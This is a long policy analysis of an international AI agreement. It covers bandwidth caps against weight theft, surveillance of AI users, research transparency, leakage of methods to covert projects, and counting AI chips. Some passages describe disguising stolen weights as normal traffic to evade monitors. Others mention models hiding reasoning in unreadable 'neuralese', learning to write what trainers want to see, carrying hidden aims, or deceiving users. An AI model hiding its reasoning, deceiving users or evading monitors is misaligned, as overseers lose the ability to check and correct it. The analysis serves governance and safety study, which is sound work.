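Astral Codex Ten claims that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take 20 years only if the thief could use no more than about 0.16% of the link's capacity. If the thief could use the whole link, the model would have to be larger than 600 terabytes for the theft to take that long. The protection therefore depends on how much of the link a thief can use before someone notices.

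The public copy makes a theft much easier to notice. A thief cannot send anything privately, and anyone can search the data, including rival companies with a strong interest in finding a theft. The copy also lasts, so a detection method invented years later could still expose an old theft. A thief who wants to avoid attention has to make the stolen data look like normal text or code, which means sending more data. If stolen data made up only 1% of what the thief sent, copying a terabyte would take more than three years, even using the link's full capacity.

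The copy also prevents companies and governments from buying research that nobody else can see. But it cannot reverse a theft, and it could make one worse. If investigators found hidden weights, they could stop the rest from leaving, but the part already sent would be in a public database, where anyone else who worked out how it was hidden could read it too.

The cap gives much less protection to smaller models. A thief with 1% of the link could take a 10-gigabyte model in 12 days. Such models may become more important as better methods get more capability from less compute. Developers can also store some kinds of fine-tuning in a file much smaller than the model, so a thief who already had the original model would need to steal only that file. If ten campuses held the same model and each had its own link of 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controlled all ten could copy a terabyte in 28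 hours, so the cap would have to apply to all the campuses together.

The two governments could also lower the cap, for example to 10 kilobytes a second. Sending a terabyte would then take more than three years, even using the whole link, but the link could still carry almost 29,000 short reports a day. Researchers who work remotely would suffer most, because they need to retrieve large files of code and results. A 10-gigabyte model could still be sent out in 12 days, so the governments might want to keep small but dangerous models on a campus with an even slower link.

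A cap that low would not work for inference data centres, which also hold the weights. A million customers each receiving 100 bytes of text a second would need 100 megabytes a second, and video would need far more. The weights there are safe only if the monitors can distinguish real model output from other data.

### The privacy of people who use AI

Governments could also use this monitoring to spy on customers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the scenario, argues that Plan A would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost everything people do with AI. Nearly all AI chips would be in monitored data centres, where devices on the optical cables would give governments the traffic in readable form. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that putting such devices on a data centre's outside connections would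 cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre.

The traffic would include business advice, product designs and political strategy, because the project expects most of the economy to depend on AI. The critique compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on a person's computer. Keeping research more secret would not help, since filtered transparency and algorithmic security use the same kind of inference data centres.

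Zero data retention would protect only a small part of this traffic. According to the critique, Plan A limits it to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Up to 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means operators keep a random share of the data, and up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. If the world used all of these allowances, full privacy would cover about a millionth of the computation, or one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 people.

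The figures look less severe for the early years. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 0.5% of them could run with full privacy, and the probabilistic allowance would cover the rest. The critique is most persuasive for the scenario's later years, when there are many more chips and people depend on AI for much more.

The critique also objects that nothing would force governments to respect even these limits. Plan A has an elaborate system to stop either country from leaving the agreement, based on each country's ability to destroy the other's compute, but nothing comparable to make a government keep its privacy promises to its own citizens. A government could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the plan.

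People would also have fewer alternatives, because Plan A bans new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Few people run such models at home, but a medium-sized company can use them on its own servers, and small providers can compete by offering more privacy. The critique's author compares them to strong encryption. Even people who don't use encryption benefit from it, because they can switch to it if they need to and the government cannot treat everyone who uses it as a suspect.

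A member of the project replied that surveillance would be an even greater danger under most other plans. Plan A would help companies in more countries build frontier models and would let the public see how companies train them, which would make it harder for governments and companies to abuse their power. The member accepted that governments could start with Plan A and later drop zero retention, but argued that other plans have the same problem and that only Plan S, the long shutdown, could seriously be called less frightening in this respect.

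The project member also offered a compromise, saying that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of inference under zero retention. In another comment, someone from the project agreed that lifting the ban would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, but suggested that defences might by then be strong enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Extending zero retention looks like the easier concession, at least for weak models that can do little harm.

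Readers disagreed about how much Plan A would change the US government's access to conversations with AI models. One argued that the government can already, in theory, read conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers. Another replied that the government currently needs a good reason to suspect wrongdoing, or has to lie about its reasons, before it can make a company hand over records. With access to the hardware, it would no longer need to ask the company.

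Another reader asked why China would accept Plan A when it could propose the same plan without zero retention. Leaving out the privacy rules would give both governments more power over their citizens without weakening either against the other. This is a serious problem for the plan because rivals usually enforce treaty terms that protect them from each other, and neither government has the same reason to protect the other's citizens. The project answered that power can be more or less concentrated. It would prefer a group of governments that included real democracies to a single global dictator, and it expects research transparency to help those democracies survive.

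Technology could provide some protection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which the verifier receives signed hashes instead of readable data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. The company keeps the readable records, but the verifier can choose some at random and require the company to put them into a secure device, which releases only an answer in an agreed format.

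Such a system could let Chinese inspectors check an American data centre without reading Americans' conversations. It would do less to protect Americans from their own government, which could demand the readable records from the company. The company would also have to keep those records long enough for the verifier to request them, so even this kind of check is hard to combine with zero data retention.

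## Weighing public research against leaks to covert projects

Total research transparency is worthwhile if its benefit to regulation outweighs the help it gives covert projects, but nobody has measured either effect well. The AI Futures Project thinks it is worthwhile. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo lists transparency second, after buying time, among the principles that a US president should propose to China.

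### More people checking the research

Outsiders currently see little of what frontier companies do. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, down significantly from the year before. A regulator who wants an expert opinion on a company's newest training method mostly has to ask the company's own staff, who have a financial interest in calling it safe.

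One remedy would be to show the research to rival companies and selected academics without publishing it. Rivals would readily point out each other's recklessness. But the government would choose the academics, and the companies would all still want weak rules for the industry. If the research is public, anyone can criticise a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Judges could also use evidence from people who work for neither the company nor the regulator.

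More readers would also make it harder to cheat inside a declared data centre. Suppose each team examining the logs has a 5% chance of noticing a disguised training run. If the teams' failures are independent, ten teams of government auditors would have a 40% chance of catching it, and a hundred teams would have a 99.4% chance. But if most teams used the same AI system to search the logs, they would tend to miss the same things, and the extra teams would add much less. More readers would not find a covert project in the logs, because its work is not recorded there.

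Openness could also simplify the rules. Planned Obsolescence argues that regulators would not have to define every borderline case, because informed outsiders, including researchers at competing companies, could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule. For example, many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, since a model might then learn to write what its trainers like to see. Several have reported training on that reasoning by accident. At present, outsiders learn of such a mistake only if the company notices and admits it.

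Criticism helps only if someone acts on it in time. One reader of the plan imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter, and they write to the American safety institute. The institute's 200 staff are also handling complaints about biased European models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the institute makes any progress with the Indian regulators, European and American companies have probably copied the method. The reader doubted that governments could slow progress by more than a factor of two in this way.

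Publication leaves regulators better informed but with less time to decide, because companies can copy a published method faster than governments can agree to ban it.

Some critics also object that a small elite would choose which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply from the plan's authors, accepts that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban extremely dangerous lines of research, but points out that research transparency would cover all the evidence behind a ban. People outside government could then dispute a ban on its merits, though they would have no vote on it.

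### Less reason to race for secret methods

Much of a leading company's advantage comes from methods its competitors don't have. If it had to publish those methods, it would have less reason to hurry to find them. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with a design that many researchers would prefer nobody built.

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception or bad intentions. A model could instead reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told METR that they do not use such designs. But neuralese might make models more capable, so each company has a reason to study it in case another develops it first.

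Under total research transparency, each company could see that no other was trying neuralese. A company that tried it anyway would give up readable reasoning for an advantage that its competitors would soon share. Under filtered transparency, the company could keep the advantage and would also have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument is weaker than it looks because a company can profit from being first even if it cannot keep its discovery secret. A competitor who reads about a new design on the day of its discovery may still need months to train a model that uses it. Suppose being ahead is worth $300 million a month and the research costs $500 million. A lead of one month would not justify the research, but a lead of two months would. Publication shortens the lead, but if the design needs a new training run, the lead will last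 at least as long as the run. After that, every competitor would have a strong reason to copy the design. Publication would therefore give regulators a chance to ban neuralese before it spread, but would not remove the need for a ban.

Publication might even speed up research. Scientists like to publish, and DeepMind and OpenAI in its early years had to let them publish to recruit them. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, an interviewer raised this argument with one of the plan's authors, who found it compelling and agreed that the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come mainly from regulation.

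Another reader predicted the opposite. Research that every competitor gets for free is a public good, and companies usually spend too little on public goods. The project welcomes this underinvestment because it wants AI to improve mainly through more compute. But companies might also switch to research that only they can use, for instance because it needs their own data or hardware.

After such a switch, a covert project would gain less from what companies discover, because a large private library of training tasks, or a method designed for one kind of chip, would be less useful to it than a better general design. Under the proposal, regulators would steer companies towards this kind of progress for that reason. But competitors would also gain less, which weakens one of the main arguments for publication, that it helps companies in more countries catch up so that no single company or government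 controls all the best AI systems.

### Hidden aims and embarrassing results

A company could train a model to favour the company's owner, or a government could order the company to build in a political bias. Users might not notice until a crisis, when the bias mattered most. Total research transparency would leave a public record of the training, which anyone who suspected a hidden aim could search.

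Auditors might miss a political bias in AI models under filtered transparency. In the project's example, American companies share a bias and train it into their models. The American auditors are too busy to notice, or they notice and approve. The Chinese auditors may be just as busy, and may not care.

The project overstates its case when it claims that publication would all but end this danger unless the American and Chinese governments conspired to keep secrets from everyone else. In its own design, some of the training data and settings stay in a database that nobody can read directly, and a company could use these to build in the hidden aim. Outsiders would then have to test the model to find the aim, though they could at least run those tests, because anyone could buy compute on the research campus.

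Publication could also discourage honest research. A company that could not keep its results from journalists and competitors might stop looking for problems that would embarrass it, such as signs that its model deceives users. The project calls this "safety theater" and lists it as a disadvantage of its own proposal. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the results, so the company would have less to fear from what it found.

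Outside researchers could do some of the tests the company avoided, but they have less money, and the company's staff usually know best where to look. Regulators could require a standard set of tests, which would help with known dangers, but they could not easily require a company to look for new ones.

### How much a covert project would gain

The strongest argument against publication is that covert projects also get every published method. *AI 2040* gives an example in which researchers think they may be able to build an AI system that learns on the job from fairly little data. Companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice. Existing safety cases depend on studying a model before its release, so they would fail for a model that kept gaining new abilities afterwards. Governments could ban the method at declared sites, but researchers on a covert project would already have read about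 it.

The project's members say they are not security experts. They would like security experts to replace their rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak with more detailed forecasts that include how long the leaks would take. They guess that 67% would leak under total research transparency. The figure is below 100% partly because some progress comes from large datasets, which stay on the campus.

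The following table is only an illustration. It assumes that training at declared sites becomes 100 times as efficient, and that a covert project that receives a share s of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, becomes 100ˢ times as efficient. The last column is for a training run that would have taken 20 years on the project's hidden chips with the original methods.

| Design | Share leaked | Covert project's gain | Length of the 20-year run |
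|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 22-fold | 11 months |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9-fold | 10.5 years |

The covert project's own discoveries would add to these gains. On these assumptions, switching from filtered to total transparency would make the covert project about 2.5 times as efficient, and switching from algorithmic security to total transparency would make it about 11 times as efficient. The smaller figure is probably more relevant, because few researchers would agree to stay locked inside a data centre for years.

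The table also assumes that publication has no effect on progress at the declared sites. If publication slowed research and efficiency there rose only 25-fold, a covert project would gain about 8.6-fold, almost the same as under filtered transparency with a 100-fold rise. If publication sped up research and efficiency rose 200-fold, the covert project would gain 35-fold. The effect of open publication on the pace of research therefore matters about as much as the share that leaks.

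### How fast methods already spread

Secrecy does not protect companies' advantages for long today. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated from public rankings that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, but added that new breakthroughs could change this considerably before 2030.

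If secrecy delays a method's spread by only four months, immediate publication would give a covert project four extra months of progress. The project would be 1.4 times as efficient if methods improve threefold each year, or 1.8 times if they improve sixfold. Both figures are much smaller than the gains in the table, so immediate publication seems to help a covert project fairly little compared with current practice.

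But the lag is a poor measure of how quickly methods leak. A developer can also match a stronger model by finding a similar method independently, by training on the stronger model's answers, or by spending more on compute, which a covert project with few chips could not easily do. Filtered transparency and algorithmic security would also protect methods much more strictly than companies do now, so compared with either, publication would give up more than four months of secrecy.

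### Whether a covert project could use the methods

Some methods save a great deal of compute in large training runs but very little in small ones. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader claimed, without evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the general point, finding that very small runs may have gained far less than the usual trend implies. If so, a university laboratory or a terrorist group would gain much less from published methods than the headline rates of progress suggest.

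This gives less protection against a state. The project's scenario assumes a covert effort with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide. The covert effort would have more compute than frontier developers were using in early 2025, so it could probably use any method that worked at the frontier then.

Developers also need compute to discover methods, because they have to test many ideas, some of them in large experiments, to find one that works. In the scenario, about half of the world's AI chips are used for research, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. The covert project could repeat only a small part of that work itself, but publication would give it the results, including the failures, so it could avoid trying the same things. So if discovery depends heavily on compute, publication helps covert projects more, even though dependence on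 compute is usually a reason to worry less about leaks.

A shortage of chips also encourages developers to look for ways to save compute. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan says that Chinese companies have turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they have less compute than their American competitors. A covert project would be under the same pressure, and could take the most useful compute-saving methods from public research.

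The project proposes letting compute grow while holding back new algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by a member of the project, says that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The follow-up post is more cautious about the modelling, saying that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

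Letting compute grow is also dangerous, because the chips would still be there if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in the follow-up post, calls them "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to the kind of research that leads to runaway progress. Publication would make a collapse more dangerous too, because, as one reader pointed out, dozens of laboratories around the world might then be able to build superintelligence, instead of one or two.

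The post suggests a version of the plan that limits compute more than algorithms. This would leave less tinder but make publication riskier, because hidden chips would be a larger share of the world's total and most progress would come from methods that a covert project could copy.

Efficient methods could eventually make even small groups dangerous. Astral Codex Ten and Barnett both expect that limits on compute would then stop working. A small group may not have to train a model from scratch. As one reader noted, it might use a newly published technique to improve an open-weight model already in circulation. Nobody can recall those models, and modifying one usually takes far less compute than training it.

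### The case for restricting publication

The proposal to place Chinese officials in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, would also make it a crime to spread advanced methods. The reader who proposed this thought such controls could last because the United States has restricted publication on some military uses of radar since the Second World War. The reader gave the transformer, which Google published and on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success, as an example of what the controls might prevent. Even if every laboratory kept working, each would advance more slowly without the others' discoveries.

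The objection was that each government could secretly run any extremely efficient algorithm that both knew of. To sign an agreement with inspections, a government only has to believe that AI is dangerous enough to justify restraint on both sides. Each government would have to refuse to run such an algorithm even if it suspected that the other already was, which requires a much stronger belief in the danger.

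The reader offered no mechanism that would keep the governments honest. They put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm, so the restrictions were only meant to buy time. A member of the project replied that restrictions would probably also make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. The project was open to stricter controls if there was enough political support and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

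If a company published such an algorithm, both governments would learn of it along with everyone else, and could still use it secretly. But outside experts would then know how dangerous a small hidden cluster had become, and could press for more thorough searches or a lower limit on compute. This is a real advantage if the algorithm saves a modest amount of compute, but it would be worth very little if the algorithm made a few hundred chips dangerous, since no search could find every cluster of that size.

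### Publishing some research and holding back the rest

A company that withholds a method can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible. One reader saw this as a reason to avoid total research transparency while people are so unsure which policy is right. It at least favours starting with filtered transparency and redacting less over time, provided that the first agreement sets dates for review. Without those dates, companies and governments that prefer secrecy would have little reason to accept fewer redactions.

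Companies can publish some useful information without revealing their methods. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that they publish how far AI systems have automated their research and give some sensitive details only to the government. Companies could also publish safety cases and test results immediately, but keep methods that save a lot of compute secret for a period. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a one-year delay would leave a covert project about a third as efficient as the declared sites, unless someone leaked the methods sooner.

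Regulators would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to make AI systems safe without also finding some better algorithms. The training records that outsiders would need to check a model for hidden aims would also reveal how the company trained it.

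## Finding and counting the chips

A covert project can use a leaked or published method only if it has chips to run it on. Before either rival relies on the other's restraint, it needs to know roughly how many chips the other could be hiding.

The count starts with an ownership declaration. Each state lists its AI chips by type, serial number, owner and location, and updates the list whenever someone sells, moves or scraps a chip. The verifier compares the list with an independent estimate of how many chips the state could have. If P chips have reached the country, the state declares D, and inspectors have confirmed that X no longer exist, then P − D − X chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium.

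The missing quantity is a small difference between large numbers, so even a slight error in P can hide it. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, an error of 1% is 200,000 chips. Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, found in April 2026 that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. This inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Treaty inspectors would have better records than a research group working from public sources, but they would also have to be much more accurate.

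A verifier would therefore combine several kinds of evidence. The sizes in the table assume that an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power but excluding cooling.

| Evidence | What it detects | Size of site | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' production and sales records | Chips that left the factory but appear in no declaration | Any | Sales records often end at the first buyer |
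| Serial numbers and inspections | Chips missing from a declared site | Any declared site | Inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about |
| Location checks built into chips | Chips that have moved | A single chip | Most existing chips lack them, and a stolen key could fake the location |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, substations and cooling equipment | About 50 to 100 megawatts, or 40,000 to 80,000 H100s | They cannot show what is inside, and smaller sites look ordinary |
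| Electricity records | Heavy, steady demand for power | A few megawatts, if the utility cooperates | Other industries use as much, and a site can generate its own power |
| Intelligence | Secret purchases, plans and messages | Any | Coverage is patchy, and agencies dislike revealing their sources |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know | Any, but more likely at large projects | The state can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest |

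### Following chips from the factory

Production is the easiest stage to watch, because few companies can make advanced chips. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and both countries would send auditors to the factories.

American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at 750,000 chips, and Nvidia's records would not cover them. Inspectors could compare a factory's reported output with the materials it takes in, especially high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need and few companies make. The current shortage also gives the Chinese government a reason not to divert chips, because hiding a large number would take them from its own best laboratories.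 The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips but could get only 16,000.

Sales records are less reliable than production records because chips can be resold. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that traders had sold $1 billion of Nvidia's chips in China despite American export bans. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Both could be true if Nvidia looked only at its own customers, and a seller has little commercial reason to look further.

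Comparing two sets of records works better. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inspections of its sites found about 86,000. The comparison reveals a gap of about 50,000 chips but not where they went. Customs data can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

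Inspectors at a declared site can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, however large the site. But a single visit provides little evidence that the chips will still be there a week later. One smuggler's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still includes it among the known cases of diversion.

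*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips after the first count. The first, which inspectors could start immediately, is to install cameras to make sure that no chips leave the building. The second is to estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. A dishonest owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but not nearer.

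The location check depends on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could respond to the check from somewhere else. The check also requires new chips, or an extra processor alongside old ones, so it cannot help find chips that are already missing.

### What satellite images can establish

Analysts can use commercial satellite images to check some claims about large data centres without the owner's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites whose locations were already public.

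The first was a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be only nearing completion in August. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original opening date, in the third quarter of 2025, was also unrealistic. The company later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase.

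The second site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to the AI company xAI and has about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, the larger of which was 150 megawatts. Images showed a third substation about the same size as the larger one, so the analyst inferred another 150 megawatts, which roughly matched the utility's later announcement. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. A satellite image from October 2025, after public complaints, showed 12 turbines.

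These results are encouraging for rules about things that stand outdoors, but much less useful for counting chips. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, against a published figure of 300. Even without allowing for the power that cooling uses, that range corresponds to about 160,000 to 390,000 H100s, an uncertainty of about 230,000 chips at one site.

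Satellite images could not show how many chips were inside, what type they were or what they were doing. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that images can reveal unknown data centres, because the buildings may look like warehouses and smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories. Clouds can hide a site, some cooling equipment is indoors, and a nearby substation may serve somebody else. Satellites are therefore more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

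Images are most useful during construction, when the open foundations may show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install. A state that expects to sign an agreement should therefore start collecting images early, before a roof covers the foundations.

Epoch AI estimates each data centre's power and compute from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies design these sites. In November 2025, its public map covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Governments have better satellites and more analysts, but they also have to assess sites whose owners don't publish their permits.

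### Power use, informants and published models

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so thermal satellites may be able to detect activity even in a windowless building. One such satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, though nobody has yet shown how well such images distinguish an AI data centre from other industry.

Electricity records could provide better evidence, especially of a single large site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the 300 megawatts that Colossus required in March 2025 with the demand of 250,000 households. A hidden stock of 300,000 H100s would draw about 380 megawatts before cooling. If its owner spread the chips equally over ten sites, each would draw 38 megawatts, which is below the size the satellite study focused on. Detection also gets harder as chips become more efficient. The computation per watt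 of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 each year, so after three years at that rate, the same computing power would need about 160 megawatts.

Intelligence agencies can find sites that don't show up in images or power records, for example by following purchases or intercepting messages. Even so, a government may know that a company used banned chips but not where it used them. Transformer reported that a White House adviser said the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi model on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. Countries declaring chip ownership would have to treat these two cases differently, because in the second the chips would be on Thailand's list.

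Published models can also contain evidence of the hardware used to train them. Before training, a computer fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, whose arrangement depends partly on the type of chip. Will Depue, an American researcher, found that traces of this arrangement survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. He found signs of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. He also reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's starting numbers exactly on a Blackwell chip, but not on an older H100.

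This is strong evidence of the type of chip used, but not of where the chips were or how many there were. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, points out that the companies could have used data centres outside China. The method also needs the model's weights. Total research transparency would keep those secret, so auditors would have to run the test inside the research campus. A covert project would not submit its weights.

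The remaining source of evidence is people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because they can test many kinds of claims and have strong precedents. Larger projects are more likely to be reported. If each of 500 employees had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 39% in the first year and 92% over five years. A government would choose its staff carefully and watch them, so the real chance could be much lower. It would also fall if the project needed fewer people, for example because AI systems did more of the work.

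### The chips that already exist

Inspectors at the factories could count new chips from the day an agreement began, but they would have to reconstruct the history of all the chips made before then.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had between 20 and 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a similar figure of 18 million for that year, and predicts 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. On that forecast, more than half of the chips at the end of each of these years are less than a year old, so most of the records would be recent. If an agreement counted every new chip from the start of 2026, older chips would make up 45% of the stock after one year and 18% after two. But the number of older chips would not fall much, and they can still train models.

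According to Astral Codex Ten, finding existing chips would be only slightly harder than controlling new ones, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records would lead to the rest. This seems right for the largest companies, but it is less convincing for chips that a government bought in secret or that passed through several owners who wanted to hide them.

The United States also has incentives and means to hide chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports a secret request for money to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. At the prices in the largest smuggling case described by Epoch AI, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, $9 billion would buy around 500,000. China could not accept an American declaration that left these chips out, but the agencies would be very reluctant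 to show Chinese inspectors where they were. The two governments might settle for counting the chips without learning anything about what they are used for.

A treaty between Washington and Beijing would miss chips that companies rent abroad unless the countries hosting them also made declarations, or each party had to declare what its companies rented. Current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimate. Fernholz reports that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

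### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the sales records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of traders in China by the volume each might sell and got 700,000. The combined median is close to the second figure because averaging two skewed distributions raises the median.

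The estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of smuggling that has been discovered, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases were accurate, smugglers would have moved about 350,000 H100-equivalents if those cases made up 80% of the total, and 2.8 million if they made up 10%. The second method is a partial check, but it also relies on journalists, who can count only the traders they find.

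The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Fernholz attributes a much higher figure to Epoch AI, about two million chips in 2024 and 2025. The April 2026 report, which explains its calculations in detail, gives a median of 466,000 chips for the same period. These estimates differ so much that a treaty should not use any current estimate as a baseline.

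A verifier could also estimate a country's stock by adding up the compute that its known AI services must need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this for China and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who counted shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign chips got 2.7 million. The agreement is not very reassuring, because the demand estimate required a lot of guesswork. Adding up known services also misses the secret work that the verifier wants to find.

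Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and most buyers probably want them for ordinary business. If an agreement promised not to punish these owners or take their chips, many would have a good reason to declare them. The verifier could then focus on chips that the Chinese government itself wanted to hide.

### What a small gap allows

If inspectors accounted for 98.5% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would remain unaccounted for. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Together the missing chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under ten days.

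With the latest estimate of 22 million, the gap grows to 330,000 chips and the time falls to about nine days. The table shows the times for other uncounted stocks.

| Uncounted stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's stock, if China has 2 million | 30,000 | 96 days |
| 1.5% of the world stock at the end of 2025 | 330,000 | 9 days |
| 1.5% of the stock forecast for the end of 2026 | 600,000 | 5 days |
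| Central estimate of chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 4 days |
| Upper estimate of chips smuggled into China | 1.6 million | 2 days |

These times apply only if one project controls all the chips and can connect them efficiently. Today's smuggled chips belong to many owners, so a government would first have to gather them, which might attract attention.

The estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips comes from the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten attributes it to the *AI 2040* supplement on covert projects. The percentage seems to refer to each country's own stock. The scenario's covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 0.25% of the world total but would be 1.5% of a national stock of about 33 million. Astral Codex Ten also describes China hiding 1.5% of its own compute.

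No one has tested whether inspectors could do this well. If China now has about 2 million H100-equivalents, inspectors could miss at most 30,000 and still meet the target. Even if they found every legally acquired chip, they would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones. Epoch AI thinks a quarter of the smuggled chips have come to light so far, although treaty inspectors would have access to Chinese companies that journalists and American prosecutors lack. The target should become easier to reach if inspectors count new chips from the start, because the older chips they missed will then be a smaller share of a growing stock.

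How much the gap matters depends on the limit. A covert project with 300,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half hours. Under Plan A, a covert project of similar size would still need years to gain a decisive lead. A member of the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very probably discover such a project after it had started, but is less sure of this than of the initial count.

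### When smaller sites are enough

Chips in a training run have to exchange large amounts of data, which is easiest if they are close together. But a state could split the run among buildings that each look unremarkable. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres.

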